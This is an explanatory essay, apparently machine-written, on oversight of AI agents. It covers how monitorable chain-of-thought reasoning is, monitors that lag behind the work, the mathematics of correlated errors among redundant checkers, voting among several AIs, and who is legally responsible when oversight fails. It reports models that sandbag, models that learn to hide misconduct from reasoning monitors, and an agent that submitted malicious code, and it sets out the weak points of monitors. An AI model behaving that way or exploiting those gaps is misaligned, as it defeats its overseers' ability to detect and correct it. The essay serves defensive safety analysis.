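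One way to measure monitorability is to change something in the task and see whether the monitor can detect the change's influence. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer in 20% of runs, and in 60% after researchers add a hint toward that answer. The hint then accounts for (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.6, or about two-thirds, of the wrong answers in the runs with the hint. A good monitor should find signs of the hint in roughly that share of them. The model would have given the remaining third anyway, so finding no signs of the hint there shouldn't count against the monitor.

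Chance can distort such measurements. In one OpenAI test, monitors seemed to get worse at detecting sandbagging (deliberately performing badly) as a model's training went on. Guan and colleagues found that the model had largely stopped sandbagging. The test counted ordinary mistakes as sandbagging, so the monitors scored lower for not flagging them. The researchers now use one part of the data to decide whether an effect is real and another part to score the monitors.

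Other tests start from the behaviour. For example, testers give the model a secret harmful task and check whether the monitor can tell that the model carried it out. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* points out that testers often can't be certain from a model's output whether the bad behaviour occurred. If they label cases wrongly, their estimate of monitorability becomes less reliable.

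Studies generally find that current models are mostly but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. Researchers have warned for some time that this may not last. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper whose contributors include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and AISI, recommends monitoring written reasoning alongside other safeguards but calls the opportunity to do so fragile.

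If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to hide the misconduct while continuing it. OpenAI says it has observed agents that did this. It therefore leaves a model's training reward unchanged when the monitor raises an alarm, so that the model gains nothing by hiding. This helps keep the model's reasoning informative to the monitor, but it also means that the alarm itself does not discourage the misconduct.

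In May 2026, UK AISI published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report on how this kind of evidence could weaken. It draws on expert interviews to examine how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. According to AISI's summary, the report considers how well today's oversight would work as AI becomes more capable. Expert interviews are good for identifying such risks, but they can't measure how much monitorability has already been lost.

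GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, was harder to monitor than earlier models. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI as saying that if monitorability declines by similar amounts in future models, it would probably soon be much less confident that its current monitoring could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI is also studying why its models have become better at controlling what they write in their reasoning.

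If an agent writes that it is going to bypass a restriction, the company has good reason to stop it and investigate. Innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence of safety, and it becomes weaker still as models gain control over what they write. A company that relies on reasoning should therefore remeasure monitorability for each new model. Auto mode's classifier is less exposed to this decline because it never reads the reasoning.

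### Monitors that lag behind the work

Even an accurate monitor can produce its result too late or apply outdated rules. Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI looked for such problems using three hazard analysis methods from industries like aviation and nuclear power. They applied these methods to a description of a typical AI developer, which they pieced together from what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* reports the results.

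The simplest problem is delay. At the time of the researchers' analysis, both Anthropic and OpenAI reviewed their internal agents' sessions after the work was over. By the time the monitor produced a risk score, a colleague might already have reviewed the agent's code and merged it into the company's software. A company could avoid this by holding back sensitive changes until the score is ready. OpenAI's newer checks at the end of each turn shorten the delay but don't by themselves stop anyone from merging the code.

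A monitor can also become outdated when a new model replaces the one it was set up to watch. The new model behaves differently as soon as it is in use, but the monitor keeps applying rules written for the old one until someone updates them. The risk is greatest when staff get a model before the company has finished testing it. Rerunning a set of planted dangerous actions with every new model would show whether the monitor still catches them.

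The human reviewers at the end of the process are not fully independent either, because the agent's explanation comes with its code and tends to sway them. Over months, reviewers also come to judge what is normal partly by the agent's code and tests. If the agent regularly overlooks one kind of error, the tests it writes will tend to overlook it too.

Staff can weaken the system further through small, reasonable decisions, such as granting exceptions to permission rules or removing monitoring rules that have never flagged anything real. A rule that never fires may be useless, or it may guard against something that happens once in five years. Its alarm record doesn't show which, but planting a test case can at least show whether the rule still works. Human review is also limited. The people who oversee Anthropic's internal monitoring get through only about 30 summaries a week.

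The analysis identifies ways oversight could fail but doesn't measure how often it does. It relies on public descriptions, so a company may already have fixed some of these problems privately. One of its methods also assumes that failures come from people doing their best under pressure, which isn't true if an agent is working against its controls. The researchers propose that developers let outsiders check by publishing summary figures in their safety reports and giving the full operating data to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute.

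## How much safety does a second checker add?

A second checker adds safety only by catching what the first one misses. It usually catches fewer of those cases than its overall miss rate suggests, because cases that are hard for one checker tend to be hard for the other. In Anthropic's test of 1,053 dangerous commands, adding the human testers to the AI classifier raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. A second checker helps most when it has different weaknesses from the first, or when it is so simple that engineers can reasonably believe it has no faults.

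### Why miss rates don't simply multiply

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of dangerous cases, and either can stop an action. If they are independent, together they miss 1%. A third such checker would reduce that to 0.1%. The drawback is more false alarms. If each of two checkers flags 5% of harmless cases, the pair flags between 5% and 10%.

This calculation is wrong when some cases are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the size of the error in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They studied systems that run several separately written programs for the same task, but the mathematics also applies to checkers.

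Let θ(x) be the chance that a checker, picked at random from some group, misses case x. Two checkers picked separately both miss that case with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all cases gives

joint miss rate = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that both checkers would fail if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between cases, and it is zero only if every case is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee prove that programs fail independently only under that condition, even when the programmers work separately.

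Suppose two checkers each miss 1% of the cases in a group that makes up 90% of the total, and half of the remaining cases. Each checker's overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 5.9%. Squaring that rate to estimate how often both miss gives 0.35%. The true joint miss rate is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5², or 2.5%, about seven times as high.

A miss by one checker is evidence that the case is hard. In this example, 85% of the cases that one checker misses come from the hard group, and a second checker misses 42.5% of the cases the first one missed. Adding the second checker therefore cuts misses by more than half, but by far less than its average miss rate of 5.9% would imply.

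The formula assumes that both checkers come from the same group and that the same cases are hard for both. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives the version for checkers of different kinds. The joint miss rate is then the product of the two miss rates plus the covariance of their difficulties. The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for one checker tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other.

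A pair can therefore do better than independence predicts. Suppose a camera performs poorly in one 10% of cases, such as those with glare, and a radar performs poorly in a different 10%. Each still misses 5.9% overall, but together they miss only 0.11%. Engineers should look for a second checker that is good at the cases the first handles poorly, even if its overall miss rate is no lower.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

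*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and every program had to pass 200 test cases before the experiment began.

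Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, when about 126 would be expected if the programs failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed.

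About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults appeared in programs from both universities. For example, several students checking whether three points lie on a straight line remembered that the angle between the points can be zero but forgot that it can also be 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would almost certainly never have failed together in a million cases.

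The second program was still valuable. In the published counts, an average program failed on about 702 cases in a million, and an average pair failed together on about 13. A system that fails only when both programs fail would thus have failed less often by a factor of 54. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been about 1,900. An engineer who multiplied the failure rates would be right to add the second program but would greatly overestimate the safety of the result.

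The experiment shows that developing versions separately doesn't by itself justify multiplying their failure rates. But it covered one small task, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson say that their result may not extend to other programs and doesn't show that using several versions fails.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Different language models often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On Helm, run by Stanford, 71 models answered 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

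Buying the second model from another company helps only a little. After accounting for other differences, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on their errors only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their makers and designs differed. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no announced connection between them.

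Newer studies suggest the same. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In a small exploratory check reported in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), all four models wrongly answered six of 46 difficult science questions. Some of those questions may be flawed, but the paper cautions against treating agreement between models from different companies as evidence that an answer is correct.

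These figures can't go directly into Eckhardt and Lee's formula because they mostly show how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The safety of two monitors depends on how often both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) covers both rates by measuring how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one is wrong. Exam questions also differ from dangerous commands, so a company still has to test its own pair of monitors on the actions they will judge.

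Shared errors can also distort the test. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it made the same mistake. A company that uses an AI to decide which actions its monitor should have blocked may therefore underestimate the monitor's miss rate, so people need to check a sample of the AI's decisions.

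### Adding a person to a classifier

Each of the 1,053 testers in the study approved or refused one planted dangerous command. Anthropic published enough counts to fill in all four combinations, so we can measure a mixed pair.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

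If either checker could stop a command, the two together would stop 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stopped 89.0%. If their errors were independent, the two would stop about 90.5%.

The bottom row explains the shortfall. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that it allowed, instead of six. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and some commands probably looked harmless to both the testers and the classifier.

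Even if the testers' errors had been fully independent of the classifier's, though, the testers would have added only about 1.5 percentage points, mainly because they missed 86% of dangerous commands. A more attentive person, or one with better information than a short prompt, could add much more. A person who caught half of the dangerous commands that the classifier allowed would raise the total caught from 89.0% to 94.5%.

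These results concern people who add their approval to every command. They don't show what a person adds by reviewing only the classifier's alarms or a few high-stakes changes.

### When checkers affect each other

So far, each checker has had a fixed miss rate. In practice, adding one checker can change how carefully another works.

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) models what happens when safety engineers use an AI to help list the hazards of a new machine. Siddique's example is a robot that cares for elderly people at home. The AI might list mechanical faults and collisions but leave out hazards specific to people with dementia. An engineer who starts from that list tends to think within its categories and spends most of the time checking the hazards already listed. The engineer may also drop a valid concern because the AI didn't mention it. Managers who see how quickly the AI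 works may shorten the schedule.

The model multiplies these effects. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 85% of hazards and the AI finds 65%. If they worked independently and pooled their lists, they would find about 95%. Siddique assumes that the AI's framing reduces the engineer's ability to find other hazards to 80% of its normal level, and that checking the AI's list multiplies this by 30%, self-doubt by 70% and time pressure by 60%. Together these leave about 10% of the engineer's normal ability. The engineer then finds only about 9% of the hazards the AI missed (10% of 85%), so the total is 65% + 35% × 9%, or 68%, which is less than the engineer would find alone.

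In the same model, the total rises to 90% if the engineer lists hazards before seeing the AI's list. The AI then adds hazards without narrowing the engineer's first search.

Siddique chose these values as illustrations and did not measure them. The 30% matters most, and it is probably too low. It assumes that an engineer with 30% of the search time finds only 30% as many hazards, but people often find the obvious ones early. Under the model's formula, the AI would have to find about 84% of hazards by itself for the AI-first order to match the engineer alone. Siddique gives 74%, which doesn't follow from the values used.

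The Nottingham mammography experiment measured how well readers found cancers that an AI tool missed. They found 71% of them without the tool and 39% with it, so they kept about 55% of their ability, compared with 10% in Siddique's example. That is still a large loss. If a tool misses 20% of all cancers, readers who find 71% of those leave 6% of all cancers undetected, while readers who find 39% leave 12%. Siddique also cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

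A person who works first can also relax because a safety net will check the result. Suppose a radiologist misses 10% of cancers and the safety net misses half of those, leaving 5%. If the radiologist becomes careless and misses 20%, the pair misses 10%, the same as the careful radiologist alone. If the safety net missed only a tenth of what reached it, the radiologist would have to miss every cancer before the pair did that badly. A hospital can check for this carelessness by comparing the verdicts radiologists reach before any alert appears with the verdicts they reached before it installed the safety net.

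### A checker simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which engineers can multiply two probabilities without assuming that the checkers fail independently. This case requires one checker to be so simple that it may have no faults.

Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which has two systems that can each shut down the reactor on their own. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults. Its target was to fail at most once in every 1,000 times the reactor needs to shut down. The secondary system does much less and uses fixed wiring, with no software.

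Let p be the chance that the complex system fails on a given occasion, and q the chance that the simple system contains any fault that could make it fail. For the reactor to keep running when it should shut down, the complex system must fail and the simple one must have a fault. Littlewood and Rushby make the worst-case assumption that a faulty simple system fails whenever the complex one does. The chance that both fail is then at most p × q.

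This avoids Eckhardt and Lee's problem because q concerns whether the simple system has any faults, not whether it fails on a particular occasion. If it has none, it will handle even hard cases correctly. When the complex system fails, the case was probably hard, but that doesn't make it more likely that the simple system was built with a fault.

Engineers still have to estimate p and q, and one mistake can undermine both estimates. Both systems might depend on the same faulty sensor, for example, or both design teams might have misunderstood when the reactor needs to shut down. These are common-cause failures. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate probability for them, C, which gives an upper limit of roughly

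C + p × q

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C. Suppose p is 1 in 1,000 and engineers are 99% sure that the simple system has no faults, so q is 1 in 100. Then p × q is also 1 in 100,000, and the total is 2 in 100,000. If the engineers become 99.9% sure, the total falls only to 1.1 in 100,000. Most of the remaining risk then comes from what the two systems share, so further work on either one brings little improvement.

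In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended this work to a simple system that is "quasi-perfect" rather than perfect.

The argument applies to the monitors in runtime assurance, but not to a second neural network or a human reviewer, because nobody can plausibly claim that either is free of faults. It also covers only the dangers that the simple checker is designed to stop. Suppose a classifier misses 17% of a coding agent's dangerous actions, and a perfect rule is added that blocks half of all dangerous actions, such as connections to unapproved addresses. The other half still depends on the classifier alone. If it misses 17% of those, the overall miss rate falls to 8.5%.

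A less certain checker can still be useful between the AI and the final safeguard. Bloomfield and Rushby describe three systems in nuclear plants: a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that keeps the plant within safe bounds, and a shutdown system as the last resort. Engineers can't rely on the limitation system for the final safety claim, but it reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive. An AI monitor could do the same for a self-driving car by changing lanes early, so that the simple emergency brake is rarely needed.

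### How many dangerous cases a test needs

When neither checker can plausibly be perfect, the direct way to find their joint miss rate is to test them together on many dangerous cases. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below m, testers must see no misses in enough cases for that chance to fall to 5%. As a rule of thumb, this takes about 3/m cases.

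| Miss rate to rule out | Dangerous cases needed, with no misses | Ordinary actions needed if 1 in 1,000 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 29,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 299,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 30 million |

Showing that a checker misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases takes about 3,000 test cases if it misses none, and about 4,700 if it misses one. Anthropic's March test of its classifier used 52 real overeager actions. Even if the classifier had caught all 52, Anthropic could have claimed only that the miss rate was below about 5.6%.

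Multiplying two checkers' miss rates avoids this work only if the checkers fail independently. Two independent checkers that each miss about 3% would together miss about 1 in 1,000, and testing each one to the 3% level takes only about 100 cases. But those tests don't establish independence. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming it at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs.

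Testing can help at more modest levels. Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers can gain some confidence in independence and detect signs that it is absent. Anthropic's 1,053 cases were enough to show that people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. Littlewood and Rushby consider direct testing feasible down to a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000.

They add two conditions. The test cases must come up as often as they would in real use, and the tester must be able to tell whether each result is correct. Planted cases save a company from waiting through millions of harmless actions, but they can break the first condition. If 3,000 planted commands are all blatant attempts to delete a database, a perfect score is weak evidence that the checker can handle ambiguous requests to clean up old files.

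### Voting among several AIs

Another proposal is to let several AIs vote. In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, deVadoss and Artzt (2025) borrow a method that lets a network of computers agree even if some of them are faulty or malicious. The method needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones, so a group of four AIs can tolerate one faulty AI. They recommend using AIs with different designs and training data so that they don't all make the same mistake.

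The method guarantees that the working members reach the same decision, but not that the decision is right, because a hard case can mislead most of them at once. In one of their examples, four of a self-driving car's five modules classify an object as a plastic bag and the fifth classifies it as a person, so the car keeps driving. If the object is a person, the vote has overruled the only module that was right.

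The earlier example shows how much the voting rule matters. In that example, 10% of cases each have a 50% chance of getting past a checker, and the rest each have a 1% chance.

| Arrangement | Miss rate if errors were independent | Miss rate with the hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Two checkers, either can block | 0.35% | 2.5% |
| Three checkers, any can block | 0.02% | 1.25% |
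| Three checkers, majority decides | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| Fifteen checkers, majority decides | Below 0.001% | 5.0% |

A majority vote almost eliminates misses on the easy cases, but it still misses about half of the hard ones, however many checkers vote. If each checker missed the hard cases 60% of the time, adding checkers would raise the overall miss rate, from 6.9% with one checker to 7.9% with a majority vote of 15.

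The Colombian law test shows the same weakness with real models. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The comparison favours the single model somewhat, because the vote included weaker models and the best model can't be identified until the answers are scored. But on 98.4% of questions at least one model was right, so the correct answer was often outvoted.

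Disagreement may therefore be more useful for alerting a person than for deciding by vote. In that test, at least one model gave the right answer in about 90% of the cases where the majority was wrong, so a rule that sent every disagreement to a person would have flagged those errors. Such a rule also raises false alarms. In the brain-scan study, flagging every disagreement flagged 36% of the product's correct verdicts. A majority vote keeps false alarms low, which is its main advantage over letting any member block an action.

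He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, report much better results from a panel of AIs that reviews changes to cloud computing systems. The panel combines different models with different roles, such as security auditor and database administrator. Riskier changes need stronger agreement, and some roles can veto a change. The panel approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5% for a single AI reviewer, and typically added 1.5 to 4 seconds.

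That is about what three or four reviewers would achieve if their errors were independent and any of them could block a change. It could mean that the different roles notice different dangers. But He and Yu tested the panel on scenarios designed for the study and left the ambiguous ones out of the safety results. Claude Code's classifier did worst on ambiguous requests in the test by Ji and colleagues, and several AIs are probably most likely to make the same mistake on such requests. A company considering such a panel should test it on those requests and count how many safe changes it blocks. Until then, a sensible default is He and Yu's own rule for models from the same family, which is to assume that their errors are highly correlated without evidence to the contrary.

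## Who is responsible when the oversight fails?

When oversight fails, the person nearest the machine often takes the blame, even if somebody else had more power to prevent the harm. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber. In 2025 a Florida jury assigned a third of the responsibility for another fatal crash to Tesla and the rest to the driver, who was using Tesla's Autopilot. With an AI monitor, there may be nobody in that position, because no person saw the action before it ran.

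### Four meanings of "responsible"

Asking who was responsible for an accident can mean asking what caused it, who deserves blame, who has to compensate the victims, or who has to explain what happened, and the answers can differ. In the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, the software and the inattentive operator both contributed to the death. The criminal court punished only the operator, and Uber paid a settlement to the victim's relatives. Only Uber's managers and the Arizona officials who had welcomed the tests could explain why such a car was on a public road.

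*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) adds a forward-looking kind of responsibility, the duty to prevent harm. In each design, the people with that duty may not be the ones who have to answer for harm afterward.

| Design | Who could have prevented the harm | Who will probably have to answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Human command | The person who approved the action, if the screen showed enough; whoever decided what the screen showed and how often it asked | The person who approved |
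| Monitoring with backup: a person backs up the AI | The person, if there was time; the company that chose the speed, alarms and staffing | The person first, sometimes the company too |
| Monitoring with backup: a simple controller backs up the AI | The engineers who set the boundary and the assumptions behind it | The manufacturer |
| Monitoring with backup: an AI backs up a person | The person; the engineers who decided when the safety net acts and how much power it has | The person, or the manufacturer if the safety net itself did the harm |
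| AI monitor | Whoever chose what the monitor checks and when it blocks | Unsettled: the user, the user's employer or the AI company |

### The responsibility gap

People normally deserve blame for harm only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that when a learning machine does harm, there may be nobody who meets these conditions. Ordinarily, the operator is responsible for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible for one that doesn't. Similarly, someone who burns down their house with a candle is at fault, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is.

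Matthias imagines a lift that continually adjusts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. Nobody gave the lift a wrong command, and its manufacturer could not have predicted what it would learn. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody can justly be blamed.

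He doesn't think human supervision can always close this gap. One of his examples is software that diagnoses lung cancer in areas without specialists. A specialist could check each diagnosis, but a clinic that had a specialist wouldn't need the software. Other machines work too fast for people to follow.

The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller object that such gaps in responsibility are neither new nor necessarily a problem. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers and courts know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but are still arguing about what it means for AI. They also don't want engineers alone to decide this.

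A more damaging objection is that a company can foresee that errors will happen without foreseeing each one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a manager who puts a car on the road, knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour, may deserve blame for that decision. Matthias dismisses statistics because we can know that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly without knowing who is responsible for a particular error. But statistics matter a great deal for judging the decision to release the product, because a company that has measured a 17% miss rate can't claim that further misses were unforeseeable.

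Unlike the lift, many opaque systems also stop learning before release, so their makers can test the version they sell. The responsibility gap is therefore smaller than Matthias suggests. It is most serious where many people each made a small mistake and none of them deserves much blame. This problem predates AI and also occurs in large bureaucracies.

### The moral crumple zone

In practice, the public often finds someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame falls on a person who had only limited control over an automated system. Elish compares this human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

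One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. But plant managers had ignored problems with clogged filters for weeks, and Elish counts the managers, the control room's designers and the regulators among those who shared control.

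Her other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Under the certification rules she describes, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. The rules have no category for a failure of the handover itself, so if the pilot fails after being given that time, only the pilot appears to be at fault.

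One objection is that operators do make serious mistakes, and the idea of a crumple zone could excuse all of them. Elish doesn't deny that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, but she argues that their share of the blame exceeded their share of control. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The technicians couldn't see the malfunction, the facts came out slowly, and the blame fell on the manufacturer.

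Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and she offers no way to calculate anyone's fair share of it. But investigators can ask what the operator could see, how much time there was and who chose those conditions. A programmer has a good defence for approving the command "python3 setup.py" if they could see nothing else, but not for approving a command that plainly deletes the customer database. Even then, an employer that sent them 200 approval prompts that day shares the blame.

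### When a rule requires oversight

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that laws and company policies can create crumple zones by requiring a person to oversee the AI. He reviewed 41 policies and found that they generally relied on people for oversight that the evidence suggests they can't provide reliably. The requirement then makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable, because a person is supposed to catch its errors. When a front-line worker misses one, the worker takes the blame instead of the officials and vendors who chose the algorithm.

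One objection is that a weak check is still better than none. For example, the maintainer who refused an AI agent's malicious code in July 2026 prevented a real attack. Green's proposal allows such checks. He wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then submit both to democratic review. A hospital could get some of that evidence by planting test cases.

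A weak check can do harm if managers approve a worse AI because they believe a person will correct it. Suppose a department would normally reject software that gets 5% of cases wrong, but accepts it because a reviewer will check every case, without measuring how many errors the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches only 14% of them, 4.3% of cases still end up wrong.

### Meaningful human control

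Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two conditions for keeping people responsible. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the tracing condition, every outcome must be traceable to at least one person who helped design or operate the system.

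According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, the tracing condition requires that a person in the chain also understand what the system can and cannot do, know that they may have to answer for it, and be capable of doing what their role requires. Uber's car arguably failed both the tracking and tracing conditions. Its software took no account of pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, and the company hadn't made sure that its operators could do the monitoring it relied on.

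These conditions don't require a person to approve each action. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think a self-driving car in a dedicated lane, with readable signs and fairly predictable traffic, could be under meaningful human control without supervision. A person who approves actions without understanding them doesn't provide meaningful control, even if every action needs their approval.

Critics can fairly object that the conditions are vague about how much understanding is sufficient and whose reasons are relevant. A company might also satisfy the tracing condition on paper by naming a junior employee as the responsible person, which would create the scapegoat Elish warns about. Defenders can reply that someone without the knowledge or power to prevent the harm doesn't count. That rules out the junior employee but doesn't settle harder cases, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci leave much of the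 detail to future work.

The tracing condition is most useful before an accident. For each way the system could fail, a company can try to name someone who understands that failure and has the authority and budget to prevent it. If no one qualifies, the company has found a responsibility gap that it still has time to close.

### The Tempe prosecution

In March 2019 the prosecutor reviewing the Tempe crash, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk, found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable as a company. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

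Blame had begun to shift toward the operator much earlier. Soon after the crash, when the investigation into the software had barely begun, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that he would not rule out charges against her (quoted in Elish).

According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, the legal process relied on a narrow idea of control, in which the operator was in control because the car would have responded if she had braked. Uber chose to test unsafe features on public roads, and Arizona's authorities allowed the tests because they wanted to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think both the company and the authorities deserve some moral blame and owe the victim's relatives and the public an explanation.

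The case only partly fits the crumple-zone account. The operator was watching a television show when her job was to watch the road, so she deserved some blame under almost any theory. But the account does fit in one respect, because she was the only one prosecuted. Criminal law requires a sufficiently serious fault in a particular defendant, and at Uber the faults were spread across decisions about software, staffing and supervision.

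### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury can divide responsibility by percentage. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

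In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation for the victims' losses was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla had rejected an offer to settle for $60 million.

Tesla maintains that the driver, McGee, caused the crash by driving recklessly. The company has long told drivers that they remain responsible. In 2015, as Elish recounts, Elon Musk said that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel, but also that the software was almost good enough for them to let go. On appeal, the victims' side says the jury heard enough evidence that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ.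 Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the regional federal appeals court. In July, business groups filed a brief supporting Tesla. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), they argue that product liability law should not impose a duty to adopt non-standard safety features. 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court applied that limit to Tesla's $43 million share, the punitive damages would fall to about $129 million and the total to about $172 million.

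On 9 November 2026 Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). If the verdict survives, warning drivers to pay attention may no longer protect a manufacturer whose marketing encourages them not to. But it would be one jury's decision on one set of facts. The jury also put most of the responsibility on the driver, so the case supports sharing blame more than shifting it to the manufacturer.

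### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

British law settles part of the question in advance. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving, and a company must then take responsibility for how it drives. While an authorised feature is driving, the person in the seat (the "user-in-charge") can't be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or careless driving. Instead, the regulator can fine the company, require changes or suspend the authorisation. The company also commits a crime if it hides or falsifies important safety information.

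Compensation is handled separately. Under an Act of 2018, when a listed automated car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victims without waiting for a court to decide who was to blame. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

The user-in-charge keeps some duties, such as making sure the car is insured. The most important is to take over driving when the car signals for it. After a transition period, the person is responsible for the driving again, so a crumple zone could reappear at the handover. How fair that is depends on whether the period gives someone who hasn't been watching the road enough time to take over.

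The Act also doesn't protect people who use ordinary driver assistance, so McGee would have remained responsible in Britain unless the government had authorised his car as self-driving. As of 2025, the government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

### When nobody saw the action

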